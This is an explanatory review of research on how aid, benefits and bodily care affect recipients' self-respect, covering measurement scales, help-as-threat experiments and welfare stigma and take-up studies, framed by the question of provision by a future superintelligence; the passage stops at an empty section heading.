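# How dependence on aid and care affects recipients' self-respect: the evidence, and what it implies for provision by a superintelligence

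## What self-respect is and how its loss is measured

Self-respect is a person's sense that they have the same worth and standing as others and that their life and aims are worth pursuing. Nearly everyone relies at some point in life on money, goods or care that they did not produce or buy themselves. Psychologists, economists and researchers on disability and old age have studied why some recipients lose self-respect and others keep it.

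Unemployed people's experiences of a welfare system can differ widely. In discussions for *Benefits Stigma in Britain*, a report by the charity Turn2us, a man on Jobseeker's Allowance (a British unemployment benefit) listed the names that others call people like him: "parasites, skivers, work-shy, lazy, stupid, feckless". *The fragility of self-respect* (2013) describes low-skilled unemployed people in the Netherlands who entered voluntary work through workfare, which attaches unpaid activity to a benefit. The projects could help them regain self-respect, in part because they felt respected there, though the gain was fragile. Two groups in two countries are too few to show what caused the difference, but anyone designing provision (any arrangement that supplies people with what they did not produce or buy) needs to understand such differences.

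That designer has to decide who is eligible, what to give, how much and in what manner, who directs it, and what recipients can give back. A generous budget does not settle these questions. *Conceptualising dignity in the context of social security* takes from the philosopher Nancy Fraser the view that lacking resources and lacking recognition are separate injuries, neither a by-product of the other. It also notes that writers on poverty stress dignity without explaining clearly how to put it into practice. For each decision, the designer must work out which option harms recipients' self-respect least and how good the evidence for that is.

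### Worthwhile aims and equal standing

The part of the definition about aims comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described self-respect as a "secure conviction" that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, and confidence in one's ability to carry it out. He counted it among the things people want whatever else they want. He also thought, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains, that people's access to it depends heavily on institutions, because the way institutions work conveys messages about citizens' relative worth. A benefits office is one such institution.

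Stark (2012), in *Rawlsian Self-Respect*, finds Rawls's definition puzzling because it is hard to see how anyone could lose the conviction that his own ends are worthwhile. A cook who has made gourmet cooking one of his life's ends values cooking more or less by definition. She proposes that Rawls is really concerned with what people contribute to a shared scheme of cooperation. The cook need not think that cooking is better than selling houses or that his contribution is large, but he must believe that it matters and that he has something to offer. Stark admits that this departs a good deal from what Rawls wrote. If she is right about self-respect, though, a recipient with nothing to contribute is at risk of losing it even under a scheme that treats everyone impeccably.

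The part about standing draws mostly on Stephen Darwall, who in 1977 distinguished two kinds of respect. Recognition respect means giving someone due weight in deciding how to act, simply because they are a person. Appraisal respect means thinking well of someone's character or conduct, and it comes in degrees. People can have either kind of respect for themselves. A claimant with recognition self-respect believes she is owed the same treatment as anyone else, and resents a clerk who treats her as less. Her appraisal self-respect depends on whether she is living up to her own standards.

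Provision can therefore damage self-respect in two ways. Contemptuous treatment threatens recognition self-respect. But people who believe that a decent adult pays their own way may also think less of themselves for receiving benefits, however courteous the staff are. A designer can improve how staff treat recipients fairly quickly, but changing recipients' beliefs is much harder.

Crego (2022), in *Three Kinds of Self-Respect in Rawls*, argues that Darwall's two kinds of self-respect leave out a third, Rawls's confidence in the value of one's plans. Other critics accuse Rawls of switching between this confidence and awareness of one's equal standing as a citizen. That may be a fault in a theory of justice, but someone judging a scheme has good reason to consider both, because a scheme can damage one without the other. An intrusive interview about income can injure a recipient's sense of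 equal standing without affecting his ambitions, while a kindly carer who does everything for a person may leave him with nothing to aim at.

Another question is whether recipients must feel an injury to their self-respect for it to count. The philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people. He defines humiliation as giving people good reason to consider their self-respect injured, so an insult counts even if its target shrugs it off. Many philosophers would similarly say that a woman who has come to accept that her interests matter less than other people's lacks recognition self-respect, however content she is. Psychologists mostly rely on self-reports, so their scores can miss recipients who have adapted to an inferior position.

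### States that resemble self-respect

Self-esteem is how favourably a person evaluates themselves, on any grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has a good opinion of himself because he tells jokes well, but doesn't think this makes him a good person. Ordinary speakers also seem to distinguish self-esteem from self-respect. In *Appraisal self-respect*, Clucas, Corr and colleagues (2022) asked 80 British students what contributed to each. The students mentioned morals, strength of character and dignity more often for self-respect, and attractiveness and confidence more often for self-esteem.

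Shame is harder to interpret. It can express a loss of appraisal self-respect, but a person with no self-respect at all might feel no shame, so a claimant who blushes at the counter may still have standards for themselves. Self-efficacy is the belief that one is able to do something. *Why the belief in one's equal rights matters* (Renger, Reinken and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with self-respect, defined as the sense of being allowed to do or say something, as others are. Life satisfaction, a person's overall verdict on how life is going, can rise because the rent is paid, even while the person feels smaller in front of the neighbours.

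### Three kinds of dependence

A single act of help, such as a hint on a hard problem or a small loan, is soon over, and the recipient can usually refuse it or return the favour. Income support, such as unemployment benefit or a monthly cash grant, can continue for months or years. It often comes from an institution, which leaves the recipient with no obvious person to repay, and other people may come to classify the recipient by it. In bodily care, somebody else washes, dresses, feeds or lifts the recipient. The recipient may be unable to refuse this care, has their body exposed, and sees every day how much of another person's time it takes.

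Findings about one kind of help may not hold for another. A student's dislike of being given a hint is weak evidence of how a woman feels when she needs to be lifted out of bed each morning, though the two reactions may have something in common.

### What the measures register

Most of the numbers come from questionnaires on self-esteem. The standard one is the ten-statement scale that Rosenberg (1965), in *Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale*, devised. Four of its statements show how the scoring works:

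| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I take a positive attitude toward myself | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (I am) "a person of worth, at least on an equal plane with others" | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| I certainly feel useless at times | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| I wish I could have more respect for myself | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Scores on the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale run from 0 to 30, with higher scores meaning higher self-esteem. According to the University of Maryland's *Using the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale*, Rosenberg developed it on 5,024 pupils in ten New York State high schools, and people who take it twice get similar results (the correlation between sittings is typically 0.82 to 0.88). Different versions list the statements in different orders, so a scoring key for one version can reverse the wrong items in another.

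The scale is reliable, but little of it concerns self-respect. Suppose a claimant scores 20 points by agreeing with every favourable statement and disagreeing with every unfavourable one. A degrading interview then convinces her that she is not on an equal plane with others. She changes her answer on that item from "agree" to "strongly disagree", and her total drops to 18, which a researcher could easily read as a trivial change. Respondents are also instructed to report their general feelings, so the scale is better suited to measuring lasting differences between people than the effect of a single interview.

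Renger and colleagues argue that global self-esteem combines three judgements about oneself: being likeable, being competent and being equal to others. In their account, the first comes from affection, the second from praise for performance and the third from being treated as an equal. Carers who are warm but talk down to recipients could therefore make them feel more likeable but less equal, leaving the total score the same. For this reason too, an unchanged self-esteem score is weak evidence that a scheme has left self-respect intact.

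To measure the effect of a particular event, researchers ask about state self-esteem, which is how people feel about themselves at that moment. These questions can detect a drop minutes after someone accepts help. But researchers cannot tell from the answers whether the drop will still be there a week later, which is most of what a designer of lasting provision needs to know.

A few teams have tried to measure self-respect. Renger and colleagues have people rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "In everyday life I always see myself as a person with equal rights". Among 436 adults in Germany, Norway and Spain, people with higher scores tended to report fewer depressive symptoms (a correlation of −0.49). This scale covers standing but not aims. The scale by Clucas and colleagues, tested on 1,910 people in all, measures whether people see themselves as honourable, and so covers appraisal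 self-respect. It predicted well-being and helpful behaviour beyond what self-esteem predicted, which suggests that self-respect and self-esteem are different things.

Baderin and Barnes (2017), in *Risk and self-respect*, came closer to Rawls's account by using four questions from a large English health survey. Feeling good about oneself and feeling useful stand for a sense of worth, while feeling confident and dealing with problems well stand for confidence in one's plans. According to the paper's online appendix, 35.5% of people have self-respect if they must answer "often" or "all of the time" to all four questions, and 79.6% do if "some of the time" is enough. The main conclusions held under both cut-offs, but a reported share of people "without self-respect" means little without its threshold.

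Other instruments measure things related to self-respect. IDinsight's *Measuring felt respect for dignity in service interactions* offers five questions on whether people felt listened to, valued, supported and treated with respect and dignity in a recent encounter. The research organisation tested them on 717 people in the United States, Morocco and China. The questions would suit a benefits office well, but they measure how the office treated people, and a secure person can be treated rudely without losing self-respect. More specialised tools include a four-part scale of welfare stigma and, for people who need care, the Self-Perceived Burden Scale.

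Behaviour is also evidence of how aid affects self-respect. A pensioner who goes cold without claiming a heating grant may be protecting her self-respect, and her hardship is harder to dismiss than a tick on a form. But she may never have heard of the grant, or may expect to be turned down. High take-up (the share of eligible people who claim) does not show that a scheme is harmless, because people with no alternative will claim even under degrading conditions.

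Interviews can reveal things that questionnaire writers did not think to ask about, such as the claimant's list of insults. But people who agree to talk may differ from those who do not, and some recipients will hide the shame the interviewer wants to learn about.

### What each type of study can establish

In a laboratory experiment, researchers randomly assign people to receive different forms of help and compare them afterwards. Because assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups is due to the form of help. This is the best way to isolate one feature, such as whether the helper is a peer or whether the recipient can reciprocate. But the help is usually brief and the stakes are low, and much of the older work used small samples of students, few of whom depended on anyone in the way a long-term claimant does. Small samples also give erratic estimates, and the striking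 ones are the most likely to be published.

Field trials apply the same random assignment to real money or services, often over months or years. They provide the strongest evidence of a whole scheme's effects, and researchers can compare results from different measurement scales by expressing them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. But a trial usually tests several things at once. If recipients of a cash grant report higher self-esteem, the money, the courteous staff and the absence of conditions may all have contributed. A trial in a few villages also does not show what would happen if a whole society received the grant.

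Surveys can describe large populations, but correlations in survey data are weak evidence of cause. Carli Friedman, research director at CQL, an American organisation concerned with disability services, found that people with round-the-clock support were 7.7 times less likely to be respected than people with support as needed. Constant support may invite disrespect, but people who need it also tend to have more severe disabilities, and others may respect them less for that reason, whatever support they receive. Baderin and Barnes found that employed people who thought they might lose their jobs were less likely to have self-respect, even after adjusting for income, age and sex. But people with little self-respect may also be quicker to expect dismissal.

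Interviews can show how an injury to self-respect happens. A recipient might say, for instance, that being questioned in front of a queue bothered them more than the questions themselves, which gives experimenters something to test. Interviews cannot show how large the effect is or how common.

Almost none of this research measures self-respect directly. Baderin and Barnes found no earlier study that set out to test how economic insecurity affects it, and Clucas and colleagues say that psychologists have paid the concept little attention. Researchers have mostly used the direct scales that now exist to study other questions. For example, Renger, Mosa and Passini (2026), in *From Internalized Equality to Tolerance Towards Others*, used one in Serbia and Syria to predict tolerance of minorities. Findings on self-esteem, shame, stigma or the avoidance of help are therefore indirect evidence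 about self-respect, and a designer should trust them more when several agree.

### A provider of everything

The same evidence must be applied to a case nobody has observed, in which a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at virtually every task, supplies all that people need. Recipients would depend on it throughout their lives for single acts of help, for income and, when frail, for bodily care. Some sources of humiliation might disappear, since there would be no taxpayers to resent claimants and no better-off neighbours who had earned their keep. But another problem could become general. Stark remarks in a footnote that a few adults may have virtually nothing to offer a scheme of cooperation, so that encouraging self-respect in them would, on her reading, mean encouraging a false belief. Rawls could set such people aside by assuming that citizens are fully cooperating members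 of society. If a provider did every useful task better than any human, that assumption would be in doubt for everyone.

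## Which features of help threaten self-esteem

Single acts of help are the easiest kind of provision to study. Psychologists have most often explained reactions to them with the threat-to-self-esteem model, which Jeffrey Fisher, Arie Nadler and Sheryle Whitcher-Alagna set out in *Recipient Reactions to Aid* (1982). Shell and Eisenberg still called it the field's dominant framework in *A developmental model of recipients' reactions to aid* (1992).

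On this model, help gives recipients mixed evidence about themselves. A loan from a friend may show that the friend cares and that the rent will get paid. It may also show that the borrower has failed at something other adults manage, and now depends on a friend who has managed it.

### From the features of help to the reaction

Whether help threatens self-esteem depends on the helper, the help, the recipient and the setting. It matters how rich the helper is, how similar they are to the recipient, and whether they seem kind or self-interested. It also matters whether the help solves the problem and whether it concerns something the recipient takes pride in. Recipients differ in their prior self-esteem and in how much they value independence. The setting includes who is watching, whether the recipient can return the favour and how many other people need the same help.

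If help is more supportive than threatening, recipients feel better about themselves, like the helper and willingly accept more help. If it is more threatening, they think less of themselves, tend to belittle the helper or the help, and avoid asking again. They also try harder to solve the problem unaided (self-help). In the model, this effort is a defence, because a person who no longer needs help no longer faces evidence of inferiority. Nadler and Fisher added in 1986 that threatened recipients turn to self-help only if they believe they have some control over their situation. Otherwise they are likely to feel bad and stay dependent.

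If the self-help prediction is right and help that hurts recipients' self-esteem drives them to manage alone, a manager who judges a scheme only by how quickly recipients stop claiming could mistake that harm for success.

### Equity, reactance and attribution

Fisher and his co-authors intended the model to incorporate three older accounts of why help can be unpleasant. According to equity theory, people are uneasy when they get more out of a relationship than they put in, so their reaction to help depends mainly on whether they can repay it. The unpleasant sense of owing a return is called indebtedness. According to reactance theory, people resist help that restricts what they can do next, even if it implies nothing about their abilities. Attribution theory concerns how recipients explain their need and the helper's generosity.

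These accounts can make different predictions about the same gift. Suppose a man who is short of money gets $50 from a colleague. A simple reading of equity theory predicts that he will feel less uncomfortable if she is rich than if she is poor, because the gift costs a rich colleague little. The threat model predicts the opposite, because a rich colleague makes his own position look worse. Reactance theory predicts no difference unless one of the colleagues attaches conditions. Attribution theory predicts that his discomfort will depend largely on whether he can blame his shortage on something like a late wage payment.

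Some direct evidence supports the attribution explanation. In an experiment reported in *Help seeking, self-esteem, and achievement motivation*, 48 female students believed that they were doing badly on a test of social judgement and that guidelines were available to help them. They sought this help significantly more often when they could reasonably blame their failure on something other than themselves. The threat model can also explain this result, since an outside cause removes the implication of inferiority, but a model that so easily explains the evidence for rival theories may be hard to prove wrong.

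### The founding experiments

The model grew out of small laboratory experiments in the 1970s. In *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient on Recipient's Reactions* (1974), Fisher and Nadler varied whether people received aid and whether the potential donor was similar to them. Aid from a similar person lowered recipients' self-esteem and self-confidence in that situation, while aid from a dissimilar person raised both. Fisher and Nadler argued that people compare themselves with others like them, so being helped by a similar person shows recipients that they could have done better, while being helped by someone very different does not.

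Fisher and Nadler's *Effect of donor resources on recipient self-esteem and self-help* (1976) tested whether the donor's wealth changes how aid affects recipients. Participants in an investment game ran low on tokens. Some received aid from a player with many tokens and some from a player who was also short, while others received nothing from either type of player. Participants whom a rich player helped saw themselves less positively than those whom a rich player did not help, and tended to do more to help themselves. Aid from a poor player led recipients to see themselves more positively and do less to help themselves. This result favours the threat model over the simple equity prediction.

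In *When Helping Hurts* (1976), Nadler, Fisher and Siegfried Streufert found that aid from a similar donor was threatening mainly to people who already had high self-esteem. One explanation is that needing help contradicts their view of themselves, whereas people with low self-esteem find it unsurprising. But help could also be more threatening to people with low self-esteem, because they have fewer favourable beliefs about themselves to fall back on when something goes wrong. By the early 1980s psychologists had collected evidence for both predictions.

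A more recent study of office workers in China fits the idea that help hurts people who think highly of their own competence. Chen, Cao and colleagues, in *The double-edged sword effect of proactive helping behavior on coworker relationships* (2025), collected 507 daily reports from 53 people over ten working days, then ran an experiment in which 216 people responded to described situations. When a colleague helped without being asked, humble recipients expressed gratitude and the relationship improved, while less humble recipients felt that their competence was in question and the relationship suffered. Humility differs from low self-esteem, however, so the study only loosely tests the 1976 result.

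### Generous gifts from richer people

The founding experiments used tokens and very few participants. *A Social Identity Threat Perspective on being the Target of Generosity*, by Sandstrom, Schmader and colleagues, reports four larger studies with real gifts and real differences in social class. In the first, 218 Canadian university students each played a game with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Before the game, the student read a sheet describing the partner's highly educated parents and expensive hobbies. The partner then divided $10 between them, giving the student either $5 or $8, and the student had to take what the partner offered.

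The researchers sorted participants by how well off they considered themselves compared with other students. Average answers, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

| Recipient and amount | Felt pitied | Felt embarrassed, guilty, ashamed etc. | Felt positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less well off, $8 | 4.33 | 2.14 | 3.82 |
| Less well off, $5 | 2.13 | 1.40 | 4.23 |
| Better off, $8 | 2.92 | 1.98 | 4.42 |
| Better off, $5 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 4.67 |

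People who got more money felt slightly worse, whatever their class. Generosity raised the less well-off students' sense of being pitied by 2.2 points, against 1.3 for the others, but it raised their embarrassment and shame no more than the others' (0.74 points, against 0.82). Some of that discomfort may have been guilt at taking more than a fair share. All four groups stayed near the bottom of the scale for these feelings.

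To see whether the pattern held outside the laboratory, Sandstrom and colleagues asked American adults to recall a generous gift and then to compare their own finances with the giver's. They analysed only gifts from people at least as well off as the recipient, which left 331 recipients in one study and 426 in another. Recipients whose finances were further below the giver's were more likely to think the giver had pitied them. In both studies, people who had needed the gift more remembered more embarrassment and shame. In the first, the few who had asked for the gift did too. But people chose which gifts to recall, and their memories of how they felt may have changed over the years.

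The fourth study is the most useful for judging cause because it used random assignment. All 142 students received $8, and they were randomly assigned to exchange information about social class with the giver either before or after the gift. Those who did so beforehand felt much more pitied (3.72 against 2.37, almost one SD). Yet on average they felt no more embarrassed or ashamed, and no less positive, than the others. Combining the four studies, the researchers estimated that having lower status than the giver increased perceived pity by 0.63 SD, increased embarrassment and similar feelings by 0.17 SD, and reduced positive feelings by 0.20 SD. So recipients readily noticed pity, but it had only a small effect on how they felt.

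The self-esteem results did not match the threat model's predictions. In the first study, less well-off students reported lower self-esteem after the game, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for initial self-esteem. These students rated themselves lower than the better-off students only after the even split, not after the generous gift, which is the reverse of what the older work would suggest. Sandstrom and colleagues conclude that a rich person's gift reminds recipients of their lower status without necessarily making them think less of themselves.

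In the fourth study, recipients who had exchanged class information felt lower in status and more submissive towards the giver, but not clearly less competent or less valued. That distinction matters a good deal for self-respect. A reminder of low social status is unpleasant and bears on a person's sense of equal standing, but people can know that others rank them low and still believe the ranking is wrong. None of the four studies measured whether recipients doubted their equal worth or how long the feelings lasted.

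### Prediction or explanation after the fact

The threat model explains existing results well. Unrequested help can threaten self-esteem because the helper has assumed the recipient cannot cope, and requested help can threaten it because the recipient has had to admit being unable to cope. Both explanations are plausible, but the model has no fixed weights for predicting which threat will be larger, and a designer needs to know this to choose between an application form and an automatic payment.

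These findings conflict when the helper is, for example, a fellow claimant employed as an adviser. She is similar to the people she advises, which the 1974 experiment suggests is harmful, but she has few resources, which the 1976 experiment suggests is helpful. One way to reconcile the findings is to suppose that help hurts when recipients both compare themselves with the helper and come off worse. The worst helper would then be someone similar but better off. Sandstrom and colleagues found some support for this in one of their recall studies, where being poorer than the giver was associated with weaker positive feelings only if the giver was similar. They did not find this pattern in the other study, and they decline to draw a firm conclusion.

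Researchers have also extended the model a long way. Shell and Eisenberg refined it to cover children, and Nadler, in *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations* (2002), mentions an application to people who benefit from affirmative action. Each extension adds features that might matter, which makes it easier to find one that fits an unexpected result.

Researchers can test the model fairly by choosing the features first and then varying them. *The Right Support*, a dissertation on help at work, did this with 1,163 students who read about help that was offered or requested, empowering or disempowering, and well meant or intended to impress. Disempowering help and the helper's motives were the key predictors of whether students felt that the help met their needs for autonomy, competence and connection to others, and these feelings affected their reactions. This supports part of the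 model, though students imagining help may not react as they would to receiving it.

The founding results have held up less well. Sandstrom and colleagues point out that the 1976 experiment and many others of the period had fewer than 20 people per condition, and that researchers treated differences that were not statistically significant as effects. An experiment with 20 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting effects on feelings as small as those in the gift studies, it would need roughly 400 to 550 people per group. The early experiments could easily have missed small effects, and they probably overestimated any that reached significance.

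The gift studies come closest to a modern repetition of the 1976 experiment. They support the idea that a donor's advantages can make generosity uncomfortable, but not that recipients' self-esteem falls. They also found little sign that recipients turned against the giver. Even in 1974, people rated donors more favourably than non-donors. A designer can therefore use the model to identify possible hazards, but not to reliably calculate how much harm a scheme will do.

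### A checklist for an act of help

Suppose a retired electrician owes £300 for heating. A local charity plans to send a volunteer with £100 in cash and a leaflet on budgeting. The volunteer is a former workmate with a much better pension. Most of the questions below come from the research above. *The Psychological Predicament of The Recipients and Its Solution* (Lou and Xie, 2024), a review of why help can burden people, also stresses the lack of choice and of any chance to repay.

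| Question | Original plan | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Will he compare himself with the helper and come off worse? | A better-off former workmate brings the money | A caseworker he has never met arranges it |
| Will the giver's advantages be on show? | He takes cash from someone visibly richer | The charity pays the supplier from a common fund |
| Does the help imply that he lacks an ability he values? | It comes with a budgeting leaflet | Leave the leaflet out unless he wants it |
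| Can he see a cause outside himself? | The leaflet blames poor planning | If it is true, a letter explains that fuel prices rose sharply |
| Does he know that others accept this help? | Nobody mentions them | The letter gives the number of households helped last winter |
| Will it solve the problem? | He still owes £200 | The charity clears the whole debt |
| Could he suspect a selfish motive? | The charity wants a photograph for its newsletter | No photograph |
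| Will he see that somebody cares? | The volunteer stays to talk | The caseworker telephones him, and the workmate visits as a friend |
| Can he choose, refuse or give something back? | He can only take the cash or send it away | He chooses how the charity pays, and can help another household later if he likes |

The evidence behind these changes is uneven. The row about other people's acceptance draws on *Effects of Threats to Self-Esteem and Goal Orientation on Asking for Help* (Chung, 2005), which found that 82 students taking tests were more willing to ask for help when many others had asked. An old man with a heating debt may not react the same way. The changes can also conflict. Replacing the workmate removes an unflattering comparison, but it may also remove the person whose kindness the electrician would have appreciated most.

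The charity's staff should be wary of guessing how to settle such conflicts, because helpers often misjudge how recipients feel. *Will I be judged harshly after trying to help* (Shang, Chen and Lu, 2021) compared helpers' predictions with recipients' actual reactions in six studies with 1,763 people. In one study, when help had gone wrong, helpers expected an average gratitude score of −0.14, but recipients reported 2.01. Helpers worried about how competent they had seemed, while recipients cared more about how warm the helpers were.

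*Misunderstanding interpersonal costs from expressing opposing views* (Chen and Lu, 2025) also found, in studies with 2,094 people, that speakers who voiced disagreement expected listeners to react more badly than they did. Speakers thought more about the threat to the listener's self-esteem, and less about the value of the information, than listeners did. Prompting speakers to consider that value made their predictions more accurate. Disagreement differs from aid, but a charity that considers only the threat to self-esteem could make the same mistake and withhold useful budgeting advice that the electrician would have welcomed.

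The charity could ask him and some of the people it helped last winter which version they would prefer. If the staff wrote down their predictions first, they would also learn how far to trust the checklist next time.

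## Deciding who is eligible: stigma and unclaimed benefits

A government that supports millions of people needs a rule for who qualifies, whereas a small charity can ask the people it helps what they would prefer. Government schemes for the poor are usually means-tested, so only people whose income or wealth is below a limit can claim. Many of those people never do. Ko and Moffitt (2022), in *Take-up of Social Benefits*, compare not claiming to leaving a dollar bill on the pavement.

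Some people who do not claim benefits may be protecting their self-respect, like a pensioner who goes cold rather than claim a heating grant. If someone knows about a benefit of £40 a week and could easily get it but does not claim it, they must find claiming unpleasant enough to outweigh the money.

### Putting a price on stigma

The economist Robert Moffitt turned this reasoning into a model in *An Economic Model of Welfare Stigma* (1983). A person has income Y from other sources and qualifies for a benefit B. If she does not claim, her well-being is U(Y), where U is a function that rises with income. If she does claim, it is

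U(Y + γB) − φ

and she claims only if this is greater than U(Y). The fixed cost, φ, is the same however large the benefit is. It might be the shame of having become a claimant at all. The discount, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes a pound of benefit worth less to her than a pound of wages. Without stigma, φ is 0 and γ is 1, and everyone who is eligible claims.

The numbers in this example are invented. A woman has £100 a week and could claim another £44. Her well-being is the square root of her income, so extra money matters less the more she has. If she does not claim, her well-being is 10.

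| Stigma | Well-being if she claims | Does she claim? | Benefit must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Yes | £0 |
| Fixed cost of 1 | 11 | Yes | £21 |
| Fixed cost of 3 | 9 | No | £69 |
| Fixed cost of 1, and £1 of benefit feels like 50p | 10.05 | Yes, barely | £42 |

Stigma hurts her even when she claims. If it lowers her well-being by a fixed 1, she ends up at 11, the same level she would reach with £21 and no stigma. She has lost more than half the value of her £44, yet she still counts as a success in the take-up figures.

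The same shame also has different effects at different incomes. If shame is fixed at 1 for both, a woman with £400 a week would turn down anything below £41, while a woman with £100 would accept £22. Take-up may be low among people just under an income limit only because they need the money less.

The design of a benefit depends partly on which of Moffitt's two kinds of stigma is larger. If the stigma is mostly fixed, one large benefit does less damage than five small ones claimed separately, and raising the amount will persuade more people to claim. If the stigma grows with each pound received, raising the amount helps less. Moffitt fitted a fuller version of the model, in which people also choose how much to work, to American survey data. He found good evidence of fixed stigma but not of stigma that grows with the amount.

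φ stands for anything unpleasant about claiming that does not depend on the size of the benefit, so we cannot use it to tell shame apart from the time spent filling in a form.

### Ignorance and paperwork

Benefits can go unclaimed for reasons other than shame. In 1995, 82% of eligible American families received the country's main cash benefit for poor families with children. A reform the next year replaced it with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), and by 2012 take-up had fallen to 28%. Shame is unlikely to explain most of that fall because, as Ko and Moffitt point out, the reform also brought work requirements, time limits and smaller benefits. Take-up of housing assistance is even lower, at 21%, mainly because there are too few homes and vouchers for everyone who is eligible.

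People may also be unaware that they qualify, or be put off by small inconveniences. In *Redistribution*, a set of lecture notes, Finkelstein (2025) describes what happened when the American government closed 125 of the 1,230 local offices where people could apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 11% and enrolment by 13%. The closures added only about ten minutes to the drive to the nearest open office, far too little to explain the drop if people were just weighing their time against the money. Attributing all unclaimed benefits to stigma would therefore greatly overestimate its effect.

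Currie's review of American and British research, *The Take Up of Social Benefits* (2004), concluded that practical obstacles probably matter a good deal more than stigma, though a definitive test might be impossible.

### Recipients who hide their benefits

Celhay, Meyer and Mittag, in *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, avoid these difficulties by studying people who already receive benefits. These people evidently knew about the benefit and managed the paperwork, and a laborious application should make them more likely to remember it. But some of them don't report the benefit when asked about it in a survey.

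The researchers compared survey answers from households in New York State with the state's own payment records. Of 79,707 households that received SNAP, the federal food benefit once known as food stamps, 25% did not report it, and 59% of households that received cash assistance did not report it. Very few people reported a benefit they had not received.

Some of these households had forgotten, so Celhay and colleagues did not treat the whole 25% as evidence of stigma. They reasoned that claiming is less embarrassing where many neighbours also claim, so recipients in those places should be more open about it. Among otherwise similar households, where the share of local homes receiving SNAP was 10 points higher, the share of recipients who failed to report it was 0.9 points lower.

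Places where many people claim may also differ in other ways, so the researchers made a second estimate using the distance to the nearest welfare office. A long journey discourages people from claiming, but there is little reason for it to make existing recipients less truthful in a survey. The fall was 1.5 points by this estimate, which is statistically indistinguishable from the original 0.9.

The neighbours' effect on SNAP reporting appeared only when an interviewer asked the questions, by telephone or in person, and not among households that replied by post. Recipients also failed to report SNAP more often overall when interviewed, but this comparison is weaker because interviewers contacted only households that had not returned the postal form.

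Celhay and colleagues think their results point to concern about what others think rather than private shame, though they cannot rule out private shame. The interviewer was a stranger, and no neighbour would have learned the answer, so people seem to absorb a local sense of how shameful claiming is and feel it even when no neighbours are present. The effect is small compared with ordinary forgetting. It was also measured only among people who had claimed, so those most afraid of stigma are probably missing.

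### Measuring stigma directly

Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026), in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, asked Americans about stigma outright, in four surveys with 11,164 respondents. They used the first two surveys to reduce 49 candidate statements to a scale of 15, covering four kinds of stigma:

| Kind of stigma | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | The respondent's own low opinion of recipients | Most recipients "waste money when they have it" |
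| Internalised | Expected shame or loss of self-worth | "I would think less of myself" |
| General anticipated | Expecting others to look down on one | "they would see me as weak" |
| Anticipated treatment | Expecting bad treatment when claiming or using the benefit | "I would be treated poorly when applying" |

Internalised stigma is the form of stigma closest to a loss of self-respect, and it can differ from how people judge other recipients. Graduates had a better opinion of recipients than non-graduates did (by 0.15 SD), but expected to feel slightly more ashamed if they became recipients themselves (by 0.11 SD).

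In the third survey, 4,376 people each read about one randomly chosen programme. Stigma was 0.31 to 0.74 SD higher for the six means-tested programmes than for Social Security, the American public pension system, which has no means test. The programmes themselves caused this gap, but they differ from Social Security in more than the means test. Most Social Security recipients are old, and workers pay into it through their wages for decades, so they can regard the pension as earned. It is unclear how much of the gap would disappear if a government only abolished an income limit.

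Internalised stigma also differed between means-tested programmes. It was 0.47 SD higher for TANF than for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. That gap is slightly larger than the one between conservatives and liberals (0.42 SD).

Lasky-Fink and colleagues then examined how stigma related to people's willingness to apply. Among low-income respondents, those who scored one standard deviation higher on internalised stigma were 18.8 percentage points less willing to apply. The gap was 12.3 points for societal stigma and smaller still for both kinds of anticipated stigma. If these associations are causal, poor people's own shame does more to deter them from claiming than their fear of other people's opinions.

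Shame may not be what makes people unwilling to apply. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to feel ashamed, and someone who dislikes a programme for another reason might say both that she would be ashamed to use it and that she would not apply. Respondents were also answering about a hypothetical claim. In the survey, 59% were willing to apply for TANF, about twice the share of eligible families that actually received it in 2012. Internalised stigma predicted willingness better than politics, race, income or any other personal characteristic did, but the researchers did not compare it with the time and trouble of applying, so the result does not overturn Currie's conclusion.

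### What makes a programme look shameful

The fourth survey gives better evidence about cause. Lasky-Fink and colleagues showed 4,000 people pairs of imaginary programmes with randomly chosen features. For each pair, respondents picked the programme they would be more ashamed to join, or said there was no difference, and answered similar questions about the other kinds of stigma.

| Feature | Comparison | Change in how often people picked it as more shameful |
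|---|---|---|
| Income limit for a family of three | $10,000 instead of $58,000 | About 4 to 5 points more often, with similar results for all four kinds of stigma |
| Form of benefit | Goods or services instead of unrestricted cash | 1.9 points less often |
| Form of benefit | Restricted instead of unrestricted cash | 1.3 points less often |
| Duration | Up to six months instead of up to five years | Less often, by a similar amount |
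| Paperwork and other requirements | Heavy instead of light | 3.7 points less often among conservatives, 3.2 points more often among liberals |

The income limit affected stigma most consistently. A programme that only the very poorest can join marks its members as very poor, whereas a limit of $58,000 would admit many working families. Respondents also generally attached more stigma to programmes with larger shares of unemployed people, immigrants, women or Black recipients. A higher limit can therefore reduce stigma both by making membership less informative about a person's poverty and by bringing in people whom the public looks down on less.

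Respondents found unrestricted cash more shameful, although it is simple to give and use and recipients may prefer it. Conservatives found a demanding programme less shameful than an easy one, perhaps because they felt that meeting the requirements proved that a claimant deserved the money. Adding paperwork to reduce their shame would make liberals more ashamed and stop some people from claiming.

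None of these effects is large, and the respondents were members of the public imagining themselves in hypothetical programmes. The experiment shows which features make a programme look shameful, but not how much a real recipient's self-respect would recover if the government raised the limit. Both limits compared were also means tests, so the experiment did not test universal provision.

### Whether kinder wording helps

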